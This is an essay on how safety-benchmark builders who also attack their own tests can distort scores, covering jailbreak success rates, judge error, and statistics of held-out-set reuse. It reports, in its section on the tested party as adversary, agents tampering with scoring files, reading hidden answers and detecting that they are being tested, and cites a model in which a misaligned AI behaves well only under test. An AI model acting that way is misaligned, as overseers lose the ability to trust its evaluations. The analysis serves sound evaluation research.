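# Safety evaluators who must both build and break their own benchmarks

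## The two jobs of someone who builds a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how readily an AI system behaves unsafely. It consists of a fixed set of test cases and a scoring rule, or metric, that turns the system's behaviour on those cases into a number. Unlike a test of coding or mathematics, it can give a stronger model a worse result, because a more capable model can produce harmful material that a weaker one could not, as Yu, Engelmann and colleagues point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026).

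Evaluators design, run and report safety benchmarks, and they want the scores to withstand scrutiny. They also know the test better than anyone else, including where it gives false readings, and a careful evaluator has to look for those flaws. Doing both jobs can distort a score.

### One hundred harmful requests

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot will help people do harm. The team writes 100 harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. The chatbot will refuse most of them when asked directly, so the team adds a few attack methods. Each one rewrites a request to get past the refusal, perhaps by framing it as role-play or having a second model rephrase it until a version works. A judge, which can be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model, then marks every answer safe or unsafe. If the judge marks 30 of the 100 answers unsafe under one attack, that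 attack has a success rate of 30%. A stricter summary, the worst-case score, counts only the requests that the chatbot handles safely under the most damaging attack.

The team also has to say which attacks count by defining a threat model, which sets limits on what an attacker may know and do. An attacker who can only type messages is much weaker than one who can read the model's internal weights.

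*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is almost exactly this test. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model past its refusals. The benchmark uses 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, four attack methods and a language model as judge. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, has a current version. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests to eight models, first plainly and then under twelve known attacks, one of which they dropped from the results. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them.

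### Breaking the system and breaking the metric

An evaluator breaks the system by making the chatbot behave unsafely, and breaks the metric by finding a case where the score is good or bad for some reason other than safety. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the 100 harmful requests but is useless. Chao and colleagues checked for this with 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Llama-2, a model from Meta, refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%, so some of Llama-2's good score on harmful requests may come from a general reluctance to answer. The degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure is called construct validity.

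In robustness testing, where the question is how well a system stands up to attack, these two activities run together. The figures from *JailbreakBench* show how:

| Attack method | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the request | 69% | 0% |
| Computed string of characters added to the request | 80% | 3% |
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% |
| Template plus random search | 89% | 90% |

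Llama-2 handles 97 of 100 requests safely under each of the first three attacks, and a reader who saw only those results would call it robust. Under the fourth attack, in the last row, it handles at most 10 safely. The fourth attack both broke the system and showed that a benchmark with only the first three would have been badly wrong about this model. On Vicuna, leaving out any single attack would have changed little.

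A team with three attacks cannot tell which of these situations it is in. A claim of robustness covers every attack inside the threat model, including those nobody has thought of. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares evaluating robustness to proving a theorem, in that a correct result is hard to get and a severe overestimate is easy. If an evaluator misses an attack, both the system and the benchmark look better than they are, and an evaluator who later finds the attack discredits both.

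### Builder and breaker

The builder of a benchmark wants it to be stable, adopted and believed. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who hoped that others would use such tests to track progress, compare models and hold developers to account. These uses require a stable test, and repairing it makes results harder to compare across versions. In an early version of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks lowered the rate of safe answers by 19.8 percentage points; in version 1.0, they lowered it by 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress in safety, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

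The breaker wants the one case that shows the score to be wrong.

Yarin Gal notes in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024) that a team testing a model against malicious users has to organise a competition and then enter it, "clearly with conflicting interests". Gal, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, had run public AI competitions and advised the British government's AI taskforce. His example is a chatbot that gives cooking instructions, tested on how to take chips out of a fryer and how to take a cake out of an oven. It answers both questions safely when asked normally. When told that the kitchen has no utensils, it recommends using fingers for the chips, so it fails one of the two questions and the measured risk is 0.5. When also told that there are no gloves, it fails both and the risk is 1.0. Each figure is only a lower bound on the true risk, because somebody might find a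 worse prompt.

Gal sees two ways for the team to go wrong. If it favours building, it doesn't search hard enough for harmful prompts. If it favours breaking, it leaves loopholes in the metric because they raise the measured risk. In the extreme case, it tunes its attack on the held-out set, the test cases that nobody is supposed to tune on, and the risk it reports is then a poor estimate of the risk on new questions.

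He also says that closing loopholes lowers measured risk and attacking raises it, but the direction depends on who benefited from the loophole. In a competition he co-organised on finding brain tumours in scans, an early draft of the metric would have rewarded a system that never reported a tumour, and some entrants later exploited a flaw in the arithmetic to inflate their safety scores. Closing loopholes like these makes systems look less safe.

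Whoever assembled the 100 requests will probably be good at breaking the benchmark, mostly because they know which requests were dropped, which answers the human labellers argued over, and which attack settings nobody had time to try. Builders of these tests are often attack specialists as well. Three members of the *JailbreakBench* team created the random-search attack in the last row of the table, and six others had written the attack in the first row. One of those six was also the lead author of a defence (a measure added to a model to make it resist attacks) that the benchmark tested. A benchmark needs this expertise, but it also meant that the team was grading its own members' attacks and defence.

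The builder's advantage is even larger with the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues publish the judge's error rates but withhold the identity of the attacks, the rewritten requests, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. Outsiders can therefore see how often the judge errs, but only the builders and reviewers they authorise can search for the kinds of answers it misjudges.

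### What pulls against an honest attack

People can become attached to their own work even without money or ambition at stake. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who design defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that after much effort spent on a defence it is "easy to assume" that it works, especially when the standard attacks fail. They write that the designers must then switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that the defence is ineffective. This calls for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, since existing attacks were tuned against older ones. Their advice is about defences but seems to apply to benchmarks too, though benchmark builders have less practice to draw on, because publishing attacks on one's own test is a less established habit than publishing attacks on other people's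 defences.

Careers and publication create a second pressure. Of the five developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed, one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing cost and weak incentives. One of them had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anybody used it. If developers get the credit when the paper is published, a flaw discovered a year later is mostly a nuisance to them. Companies may also want publicity, and one interviewee thought that corporations often publish safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". The study interviewed only five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so it illustrates these pressures without showing how common they are. Nobody in it described hiding a flaw. Ambition can also favour a benchmark that finds many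 failures, because a researcher whose paper presents a new attack gains from a high success rate.

Evaluators can also have a conflict of interest because the party being tested pays or employs them. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the leading AI companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what gets published. Outside evaluators typically get access because a company invites or hires them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse payment that depends on the outcome. Evaluators can have a financial interest even without a contract, since many experts in the field hold equity in the companies (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

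Ties of this sort are common and prove nothing about a result. The MLCommons paper has many authors, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight tested models are Google's. The team picked the models by download counts, which left little room for favouritism in that choice.

These pressures need different remedies. Removing the financial stake does not help when an evaluator is fond of the test, and an unpaid academic can still need citations for the benchmark.

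### Which way the score goes wrong

Too little attacking makes a system look safer than it is. Llama-2 tested without the fourth attack is a clear example. An evaluator can make this error without bad intent by stopping early, running attacks on default settings or defining the threat model narrowly.

Counting attacks as successful too generously makes a chatbot look less safe than it is. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. The crudest judge, which matched fixed phrases, wrongly flagged 64.2% of harmless answers and missed 9.1% of harmful ones. If 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers were truly harmful, a judge with those error rates would report about 67. The judge they chose wrongly flagged 11.6% and missed 5.5%, so it would report about 20. (A third of the examples were harmless ones chosen because they resembled harmful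 ones, so the overcount may be smaller in practice.) A judge can also be too lenient. Another candidate missed 60.9% of the harmful answers, which hides successful attacks as much as not running them would.

The errors push the score in opposite directions, so they can cancel and leave it close to the truth by accident. The score alone doesn't show which error affected it. To find out, someone has to do two separate jobs: run a stronger attack to see whether the score falls, and reread the answers the judge marked.

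In the MLCommons results, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or answered in a form the judge could not read, but they cannot yet tell which. In a sample labelled by people, their judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole run, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled sample was presumably harder to judge than most of the answers, so we don't know how large the error in the published figures is, or whether they are too high or too low.

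### The tested party as the adversary

Some researchers would say that this attention to the evaluator's motives is misplaced, since the party being tested has the most to gain from a false result. Gal himself opens with Volkswagen, whose cars detected laboratory conditions and cut their emissions during the test, then polluted at up to 40 times the American limit on the road.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether agents, meaning models that run programs and use tools, can find security flaws. Such an agent can attack the test itself by reading the hidden answers or tampering with the scoring files, which may be easier than solving the task. The paper cites an audit that achieved a 100% exploitation rate on benchmarks including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two widely used tests of programming and command-line work.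 In a web-search benchmark, some agents worked out that they were being tested and searched online for the benchmark's specification. Developers can also inflate scores by tuning models to a test's format, a practice known as "bench-maxxing".

For agents, this view looks right, or close to it. It applies less to the running example, where a chatbot that only returns text can't reach the scoring files, although its developer can still train it on the 100 requests. But even when the test-taker is hostile, the evaluator still has both jobs. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest instructing an agent to cheat and treating the benchmark as secure if the agent can't do so within a fixed budget, say $10,000. Someone, often the builder, has to choose that budget and decide when to stop. Secrecy, the usual protection against tuning, also shuts out independent breakers. Maple and colleagues keep their attack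 set private partly so that developers can't optimise against it, and they mention only one completed review of the attacks, by an MLCommons member organisation.

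## Why a robustness score depends on how hard its author attacks

The true worst-case score has a simple formula. If A is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and s(a) is the share of test cases that the system handles safely under attack a, then

$$\text{true score} = \min_{a \in A} s(a)$$

Nobody can run every attack in A. The evaluator runs a smaller set, T, and reports the lowest score in it:

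$$\text{reported score} = \min_{a \in T} s(a) \ \ge\ \text{true score}$$

Leaving an attack out of a minimum can raise the result or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. So with an accurate judge, the reported score is either right or too high. (A judge that flags harmless answers can push it below the true score.)

Suppose role-play gets harmful answers to 30 of the 100 harmful requests and rewriting gets harmful answers to 25. The scores are 0.70 and 0.75, and the team reports the lower one. If the team had tried only rewriting, it would have reported 0.75. If a third attack that nobody on the team thought of would have worked on 60 requests, the true score is at most 0.40.

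A real attacker can also pick a different attack for each request, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a test case as safe only if it survives every attack tried. If role-play and rewriting both succeed on 10 of the 100 requests, then at least one of them succeeds on 45, and the score is 0.55 instead of 0.70. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the score against the worst single attack is often very close to this stricter score. The inequality holds for both versions, since an extra attack can only reduce the number of cases counted as safe.

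Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search for rare failures. A few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate a system's average behavior, but Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. An attacker deliberately looks for that failure, so how low the reported score goes depends on the attacker's skill and time.

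### What a clean search proves

Suppose the team attacks its own benchmark, looking for a flaw, such as an overlooked attack, that would greatly lower the scores. If there is a flaw, each day of searching has a 10% chance of finding it. The team would then miss it 59% of the time after five days (0.9 to the fifth power) and 12% of the time after twenty.

The chance that a flaw remains also depends on how likely a flaw was at the start. Suppose that likelihood was 50%, so 100 of 200 such benchmarks have a flaw. After five days, 59 of the flawed benchmarks still look clean, as do all 100 sound ones. A benchmark that looks clean therefore has a 59 in 159 chance of being flawed, or 37%. After twenty days, the chance falls to 12 in 112, or 11%.

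This treats each day as an independent attempt, which gives too much credit to a team that keeps trying variations on the same ideas. Suppose instead that the team has a 0.2 chance per day of finding half of all possible flaws, and would never think of the other half. The chance of success on the first day is still 0.1, but after twenty clean days the chance that a flaw remains is 34%, and more clean days can't bring it below a third. A benchmark's builders are especially prone to this problem because, although they know where the weak spots are, an assumption that caused a flaw can also stop them from looking for it.

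Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws the line between trials strictly. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed, and with nothing carried over. Kaur works at the research arm of a security vendor and describes the mathematics as elementary, but it is useful here. A clean result from n independent trials multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by

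$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

where q₁ is the chance that the procedure turns up harm in an unsafe model and q₀ is the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. (In the example of daily searches, q₁ is 0.1 and q₀ is zero.)

Kaur uses illustrative numbers to show that a red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, can have a high attack success rate and still reveal little about whether a model is safe. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign with no successful attacks cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, the same result cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5, and a successful attack mostly reflects the team's skill.

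When a model gives no harmful answers to a fixed list of prompts, the result puts an upper limit on its harm rate for similar prompts, but not on what a new attack could do. Kaur calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts puts the harm rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, if the prompts are independent. The same formula gives a limit of about 3% for 100 prompts.

### "No flaw found" without the effort behind it

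A reader who sees only "we found no flaw" can't tell how likely it is that a flaw exists. The chance is 37% if the team searched for five days, 11% if it searched for twenty, and still 50% if it didn't search at all.

Knowing how many days searchers spent without finding a weakness isn't enough to interpret the result. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a weakness. If searchers have a 1% chance per day of finding it when it exists, twenty days without success only lower the evaluator's estimate to 45%. To estimate that daily chance, somebody has to give the searchers a model with a known weakness and count how often they find it. Kaur writes that without this rate a clean result "cannot be weighed at all", and that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report the rate. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues similarly advised trying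 any new attack on systems already known to be broken. Even simpler figures are often missing. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials.

The effort an attacker spends can change the verdict. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's attackers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in both. Breaking the first system took 10 minutes of expert time and used a weakness that was already public, while breaking the second took more than 7 hours and a new attack. A report that recorded only "broken" or "not broken" would list both as broken. An evaluator who stopped after one hour would probably have called the first broken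 and the second robust, and one who stopped after five minutes might have passed both.

Reporting how many hours it took to break a system is more useful than reporting a pass or fail, but the hours also depend on who is searching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tested model's access to tools among the things that can change the outcome. The institute's forty-fold difference in effort comes from comparing two searches, so some of it could be luck, but the gap is large enough that the second system was very likely harder to break.

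Product security has the same problem. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart-card chips. Laboratories evaluate the products, and separate national bodies issue the certificates. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of how these evaluations fail, the depth of the search for vulnerabilities depends on the evaluator's "skill, curiosity, and remaining calendar", but buyers tend to imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. The study also notes that the vendor chooses the laboratory, which puts commercial pressure on decisions about how far to search. Even skilled evaluators can miss serious flaws, such as ROCA, which researchers found in chips certified at high assurance levels.

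### What one more break is worth

Nobody seems to have measured what different authors gain from finding one more successful attack, so any comparison of those gains has to rely on reasoning about how research careers work.

Researchers who propose a defence usually lose by breaking it. Each successful attack lowers the robustness score that the paper is meant to show off, and if the defence can't be repaired, there may be no paper. It is therefore tempting to stop once the standard attacks have failed.

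The main result of an attack paper is a successful break, so its author searches hard for a convincing one. The author then loses interest, because raising the success rate from 90% to 95% adds little to the paper. Someone who searches for months and breaks nothing has little to publish, so others rarely hear about failed searches.

Benchmark authors have mixed incentives. An attack that breaks well-known models makes the benchmark look demanding and useful, unless every model fails, because then the benchmark can't rank them. An attack that breaks the metric means they have to repair it and write about its limitations in the paper. I expect them to stop attacking once the scores are spread out and the deadline is near. After publication, even an attack that breaks only the models is a nuisance, because someone has to rerun every model to keep the comparison fair.

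These payoffs can affect how long a searcher continues. As before, there is a 50% chance of a flaw at the start and, if one exists, a 0.1 chance of finding it each day. A searcher who cares only about the gain from a find, measured in days of work, continues while the chance of a find tomorrow multiplied by that gain exceeds one day. The chance of a find starts at 5% and shrinks with every day without a find.

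| Searcher's gain from finding the flaw | Clean days before stopping | Chance that a flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 days of work | 0 | 50% |
| 25 days | 4 | 40% |
| 50 days | 14 | 19% |
| 500 days | 37 | 2% |

The gains are invented. All four searchers are honest and have the same skill and beliefs, and each could truthfully write "we know of no flaw". If the flaw would do a lot of harm to other people, the last row is closer to what the public would want, but few authors have that much to gain from finding it.

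An author can also protect a score by shrinking A, the set of allowed attacks, and a reader who compares only the scores won't notice. A narrower threat model weakens the claim without making it false, and under the rules Carlini and colleagues propose, an attack from outside the threat model doesn't count as a break. Some narrowing is legitimate, because a claim to resist every conceivable attack would be easy to refute. But *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date.

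### When it pays to break your own work first

An author who wants to protect their reputation has a reason to look for a flaw if an outsider is likely enough to expose it later. Let B be what the author loses by finding and admitting the flaw, L the loss if an outsider exposes it, and r the chance that an outsider does. Ignoring the effort of the search, the author gains from finding the flaw when r × L is greater than B. If L is twice B, r has to be above 50%.

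For most work, r is probably lower than that. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that ten papers proposed defences for every one that re-tested published defences. One re-testing paper can cover several defences, so the chance of a re-test was not simply 10%, but it was small for an obscure defence.

Replication is more of a threat when it takes less work. Carlini and colleagues report that one team re-testing a group of defences from 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Working code from the original authors would have saved most of the rebuilding time. Publishing code therefore raises r and gives the author more reason to search for attacks first. Withholding attacks or judge instructions, as MLCommons does, lowers r.

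Before publication, a benchmark author who finds a new attack can add it and improve the benchmark, whereas a defence author who finds one may be unable to repair the defence. The reputational argument should therefore work better for benchmarks than for defences, at least until the paper is out.

Readers could also impose some discipline by distrusting authors who don't report their effort. In the economic model in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender runs experiments in private and discloses only some of them, as a drug company might when choosing which trials to show a regulator. A receiver who knows this discounts the evidence. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, find that such a sender can still persuade if each signal is precise enough and there are enough favourable ones to show. If the sender can show only a limited number of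 signals, persuasion fails when the sender has too much at stake.

Applied to benchmarks, this suggests that a long record of failed attacks should persuade even a suspicious reader if each attack works on a system known to be weak, whereas a team's claim that it tried hard should not. But the models assume that the reader understands the game, and the Common Criteria buyers who picture weeks of expert attack don't seem to.

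### The evaluator as a player with interests

Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, offer a more general way to describe an evaluator who wants something. Earlier models of people gaming a test usually had two players, the evaluator and the subject, and took the evaluator's aims as given. Laufer and colleagues add society as a third player. They start with all the possible states a subject could be in, and mark out four sets:

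- Iₛ, the states that society wants the test to identify
- Iₑ, the states that the evaluator wants to identify
- P, the states that pass the test
- R, the states that the subject can reach with the effort it can afford

An evaluation is good when a feasible state passes it if and only if the state is in Iₛ. The main example is a law firm that interviews applicants over golf because it wants recruits from wealthy families. A strong applicant from a poor family who takes golf lessons and gets the job has gamed the firm's test, but society gets the lawyer it wanted.

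For the 100 requests, a state is a complete description of a chatbot, including how it would answer any prompt. Suppose society wants chatbots that stay safe under every allowed attack, and a chatbot passes if it handles 95 of the 100 requests safely under the attacks the team ran. Suppose also that the evaluator hopes for more business from one developer, the client.

| Chatbot | In Iₛ? | In Iₑ? | In P? |
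|---|---|---|---|
| The client's, safe under every allowed attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The client's, unsafe under an attack nobody ran | No | Yes | Yes |
| A competitor's, safe, but with refusals the judge misreads | Yes | No | No |
| A competitor's, trained on the 100 requests and unsafe on others | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, neither the client nor the evaluator has a reason to complain about the missing attack. This resembles Laufer and colleagues' account of grade inflation, in which the university and the student both benefit from high marks and only outsiders lose. The last row is a matter of R, since training on 100 known requests takes little effort. The first row may currently lie outside R, because the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its report.

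Laufer and colleagues also describe how the error in every measurement gives evaluators "wiggle room". An evaluator with a private aim can blame a convenient result on the limits of the method. In robustness testing the limit is time. A team that stopped early because it liked the score can publish the same sentence about future work as a team that ran out of money.

The model uses fixed sets and leaves out the effort of searching for new attacks. An evaluator can't tell whether the client's chatbot belongs in the first row or the second without looking for the missing attack, and adding that attack to the benchmark changes P. The model also treats the evaluator's aims as a single set, which fits a law firm with a preference better than a person who wants the benchmark to hold up but is supposed to try to break it. Laufer and colleagues see no reason to stop at three players, so one could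 add a fourth who attacks the test. That player would represent an outside critic, but not an evaluator who has to keep deciding whether to attack their own benchmark.

Other formal work covers related problems. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy another. The AI gains if it is deployed and takes its preferred action, so it has a reason to behave well in the test. The evaluator gains from a good deployment and loses from a bad one, but has no separate stake in the test's reputation. In the persuasion models, a searcher can hide bad news but doesn't own the measuring instrument.

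No published formal model appears to describe an evaluator who both builds a benchmark and tries to break it. Such a model would have to let the evaluator choose a level of effort that readers can't see, gain from some discoveries and lose from others, and change the benchmark after each discovery.

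## What repeated revision does to a benchmark in theory

Each time evaluators change a benchmark and rerun it, they learn how much the change moves the score and which weaknesses remain. Suppose the judge marks 30 of 100 answers unsafe. The team is unsure about the judge, so it tries three changes.

| Change | Marked unsafe | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Treat vague, general advice as safe | 24 of 100 | Six answers depend on how the team defines harm |
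| Drop five requests that the human labellers argued over | 26 of 95 (27%) | Four of the five counted against the chatbot |
| Add a second judge and accept a flag from either | 37 of 100 | The judges disagree about at least seven answers |

A careful team would use this information to repair the metric by rereading the six vague answers, rewriting the five requests and asking people to label the seven disputed answers. A team could also use it to choose a result, publishing the version with 24 if it wants the chatbot to look good or the one with 37 if it wants an alarming result. Either version would be easy to defend in a paper, and readers would see only the published one. None of these changes would reveal whether the chatbot is vulnerable to attacks that the team didn't run.

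### Choosing among equally good versions

Suppose a team has ten equally defensible versions of a benchmark, and each gives the true score plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-scoring version is on average about 3.1 points too high, and the lowest-scoring version is about 3.1 points too low. With two versions to choose from, the average excess is 1.1 points, and with a hundred it is 5.0. Publishing the average of all ten scores would add no bias and leave a typical error of about 0.6 points.

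Real versions of a benchmark share most of their requests and answers, so their errors overlap. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all ten versions, the expected excess falls to 1.5 points, because the team can select only on the part that differs.

A team that keeps revising a benchmark while the score looks wrong, and stops when it looks right, is also selecting its result, even if nobody intends to. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes choosing an analysis after seeing the data as a hidden form of multiple comparison, which standard significance levels don't reflect.

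One remedy is to choose the version using one set of cases and report its score on a held-out set. This removes the selection error that comes from the choice of cases, but not the effect of a lenient definition of harm. A held-out set works properly only once, however, and new labelled cases are expensive, so teams tend to reuse the old set.

### Why a held-out set wears out

Suppose people have labelled 300 answers, and the team checks candidate judges against those labels. If the team fixes all k candidates before looking at the results, a standard inequality limits the damage. For n labelled answers drawn at random,

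$$\Pr(\text{some estimate is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 300 labels and 95% confidence, the measured agreement of six judges is within 9.6 percentage points of the true value for all six. For 100 judges, the margin is 11.8 points. Trying many more judges widens the margin only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of judges.

The inequality no longer applies once the team designs a judge using earlier results. Any 300 answers have accidental features that another 300 would not share. A judge fixed in advance can match those features only by luck, but the team learns a little about them from each score it sees and can use that to design the next judge.

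*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how quickly this effect accumulates. Applied to judges, the attack starts with many that ignore the answers and flip a coin for each one. Each agrees with the 300 human labels about half the time, give or take 2.9 points. The judges that scored above 50% then vote on every answer. The table gives the approximate agreement between that vote and the team's 300 labels, although each judge is right only half the time on new answers.

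| Coin-flip judges tried | Best single judge | Vote of the above-average judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 57% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 85% |

The best single judge benefits from one large chance deviation, whereas the vote combines hundreds of small ones. The vote's error grows with √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for judges fixed in advance. The coin-flip judges can also all be fixed in advance. Only the final vote depends on the results, so a single adaptive step is enough to produce the larger error, as Dwork and colleagues point out.

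Ordinary work can have the same effect without an attacker. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables, none of which had any relation to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out cases. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst's mistake was to use the held-out set both to choose variables and to test the classifier.

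### The cost of adaptive questions

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares how many cases an evaluator needs to answer k questions about averages, each to within α. The last column of the table gives the number of cases needed for 100 questions, as a multiple of 1/α². The table leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors, so only the rough proportions matter.

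| How the questions arise and what the evaluator reports | Cases needed | Multiple for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact averages | log(k)/α² | 5 |
| Adaptive, exact averages | k/α² | 100 |
| Adaptive, averages with random noise added | √k/α² | 10 |
| Adaptive in r rounds, with a special algorithm | r·log(k)/α² | 14 for three rounds |

Adding noise to an answer makes it less accurate for the sample, but can make a long series of answers more accurate for the wider population. The noise hides the influence of any single case, so the analyst learns less about patterns that occur in the sample only by chance. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing information about individuals.

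The last row, from the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues, fits benchmark revision well because teams usually revise in batches. If a team compares 100 judges in three batches, the number of cases it needs depends mainly on the three rounds, and the algorithm counts only rounds in which the analyst overfits. The same paper has a method that can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in the number of cases, but it takes far too long to run on realistic data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer many more than n² adaptive questions.

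The 2015 follow-up proposes a procedure called Thresholdout for held-out sets. The analyst works freely on a training set and asks the procedure to check each result. If the training and held-out averages are close, the procedure returns the training average, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation with no real pattern, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

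### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, has a similar problem with its public leaderboards, because competitors submit predictions, see a score and try again. Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder mechanism, which reveals less. It compares each submission's score with the competitor's best score so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

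With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, a competitor can improve only about twenty times, however many submissions they make. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing about the hidden labels. For k submissions and n test cases, Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best score is with high probability at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

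An ordinary leaderboard can have an error of the order of √(k/n), and no leaderboard can guarantee less than the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder does better than an ordinary leaderboard partly because it estimates only the best result so far and gives no score for a failed submission.

The guarantee also assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed for an error of ε grows as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts.

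Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard, and there had been little overfitting in the original competition. They suggest that people who check only whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. So reusing a test set doesn't necessarily ruin it, and the worst case requires someone who exploits small differences in the score.

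A team could use the Ladder when revising a judge, learning only whether the new version agrees with the human labels clearly better than the old one. This protects the estimate of agreement but makes the judge harder to fix, because somebody has to read the answers it got wrong, and reading them reveals far more than a score does. The team can use those answers to guide development, but it needs fresh ones for the final estimate.

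Safety benchmarks are also small. With 100 cases and 20 submissions, the Ladder's error expression comes to 0.42, ignoring constant factors, which is too large to be a useful guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual error would probably be much lower, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

The results of Bassily and colleagues apply to averages and to any other summary that changes by at most 1/n when one of the n cases changes. The lowest score over a fixed list of attacks is such a summary, so an evaluator can protect a reported worst-case score against overfitting to the requests, though not against attacks missing from the list.

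### Rewarding tasks that nobody listed

In the leaderboard theory, a competitor exploits chance features of the test sample. A developer can also learn which topics the test covers and neglect the rest. Adding test cases on the same topics wouldn't prevent this. *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

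F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, where a task can be one prompt or a whole dataset. The evaluator knows only some of them. Each task f has a weight μ(f) for how much it matters, and f(θ) is the score of model θ on it. The value of a model to society is the weighted average

$$u(\theta) = \sum_{f \in F} \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer builds a model, and then the evaluator runs the test. The developer wants the highest published score.

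Suppose the 100 requests are all in English, and the developer has noticed that its chatbot gives harmful answers in Welsh, a language the evaluator has never thought of. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of requests, fixing the Welsh answers won't raise the chatbot's score, because only tasks on the list count. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed published test that misses part of F, there are tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. The proof constructs a bad case, so it doesn't show that every fixed test fails. For example, a chatbot that becomes safer in English might also become safer in Welsh.

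The evaluator can get a better result by keeping its tasks private and drawing one at random after the developer has finished. The developer then has to guess what the private set contains. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the draw will be a Welsh request, it has a reason to fix the problem, even though the evaluator has no Welsh requests.

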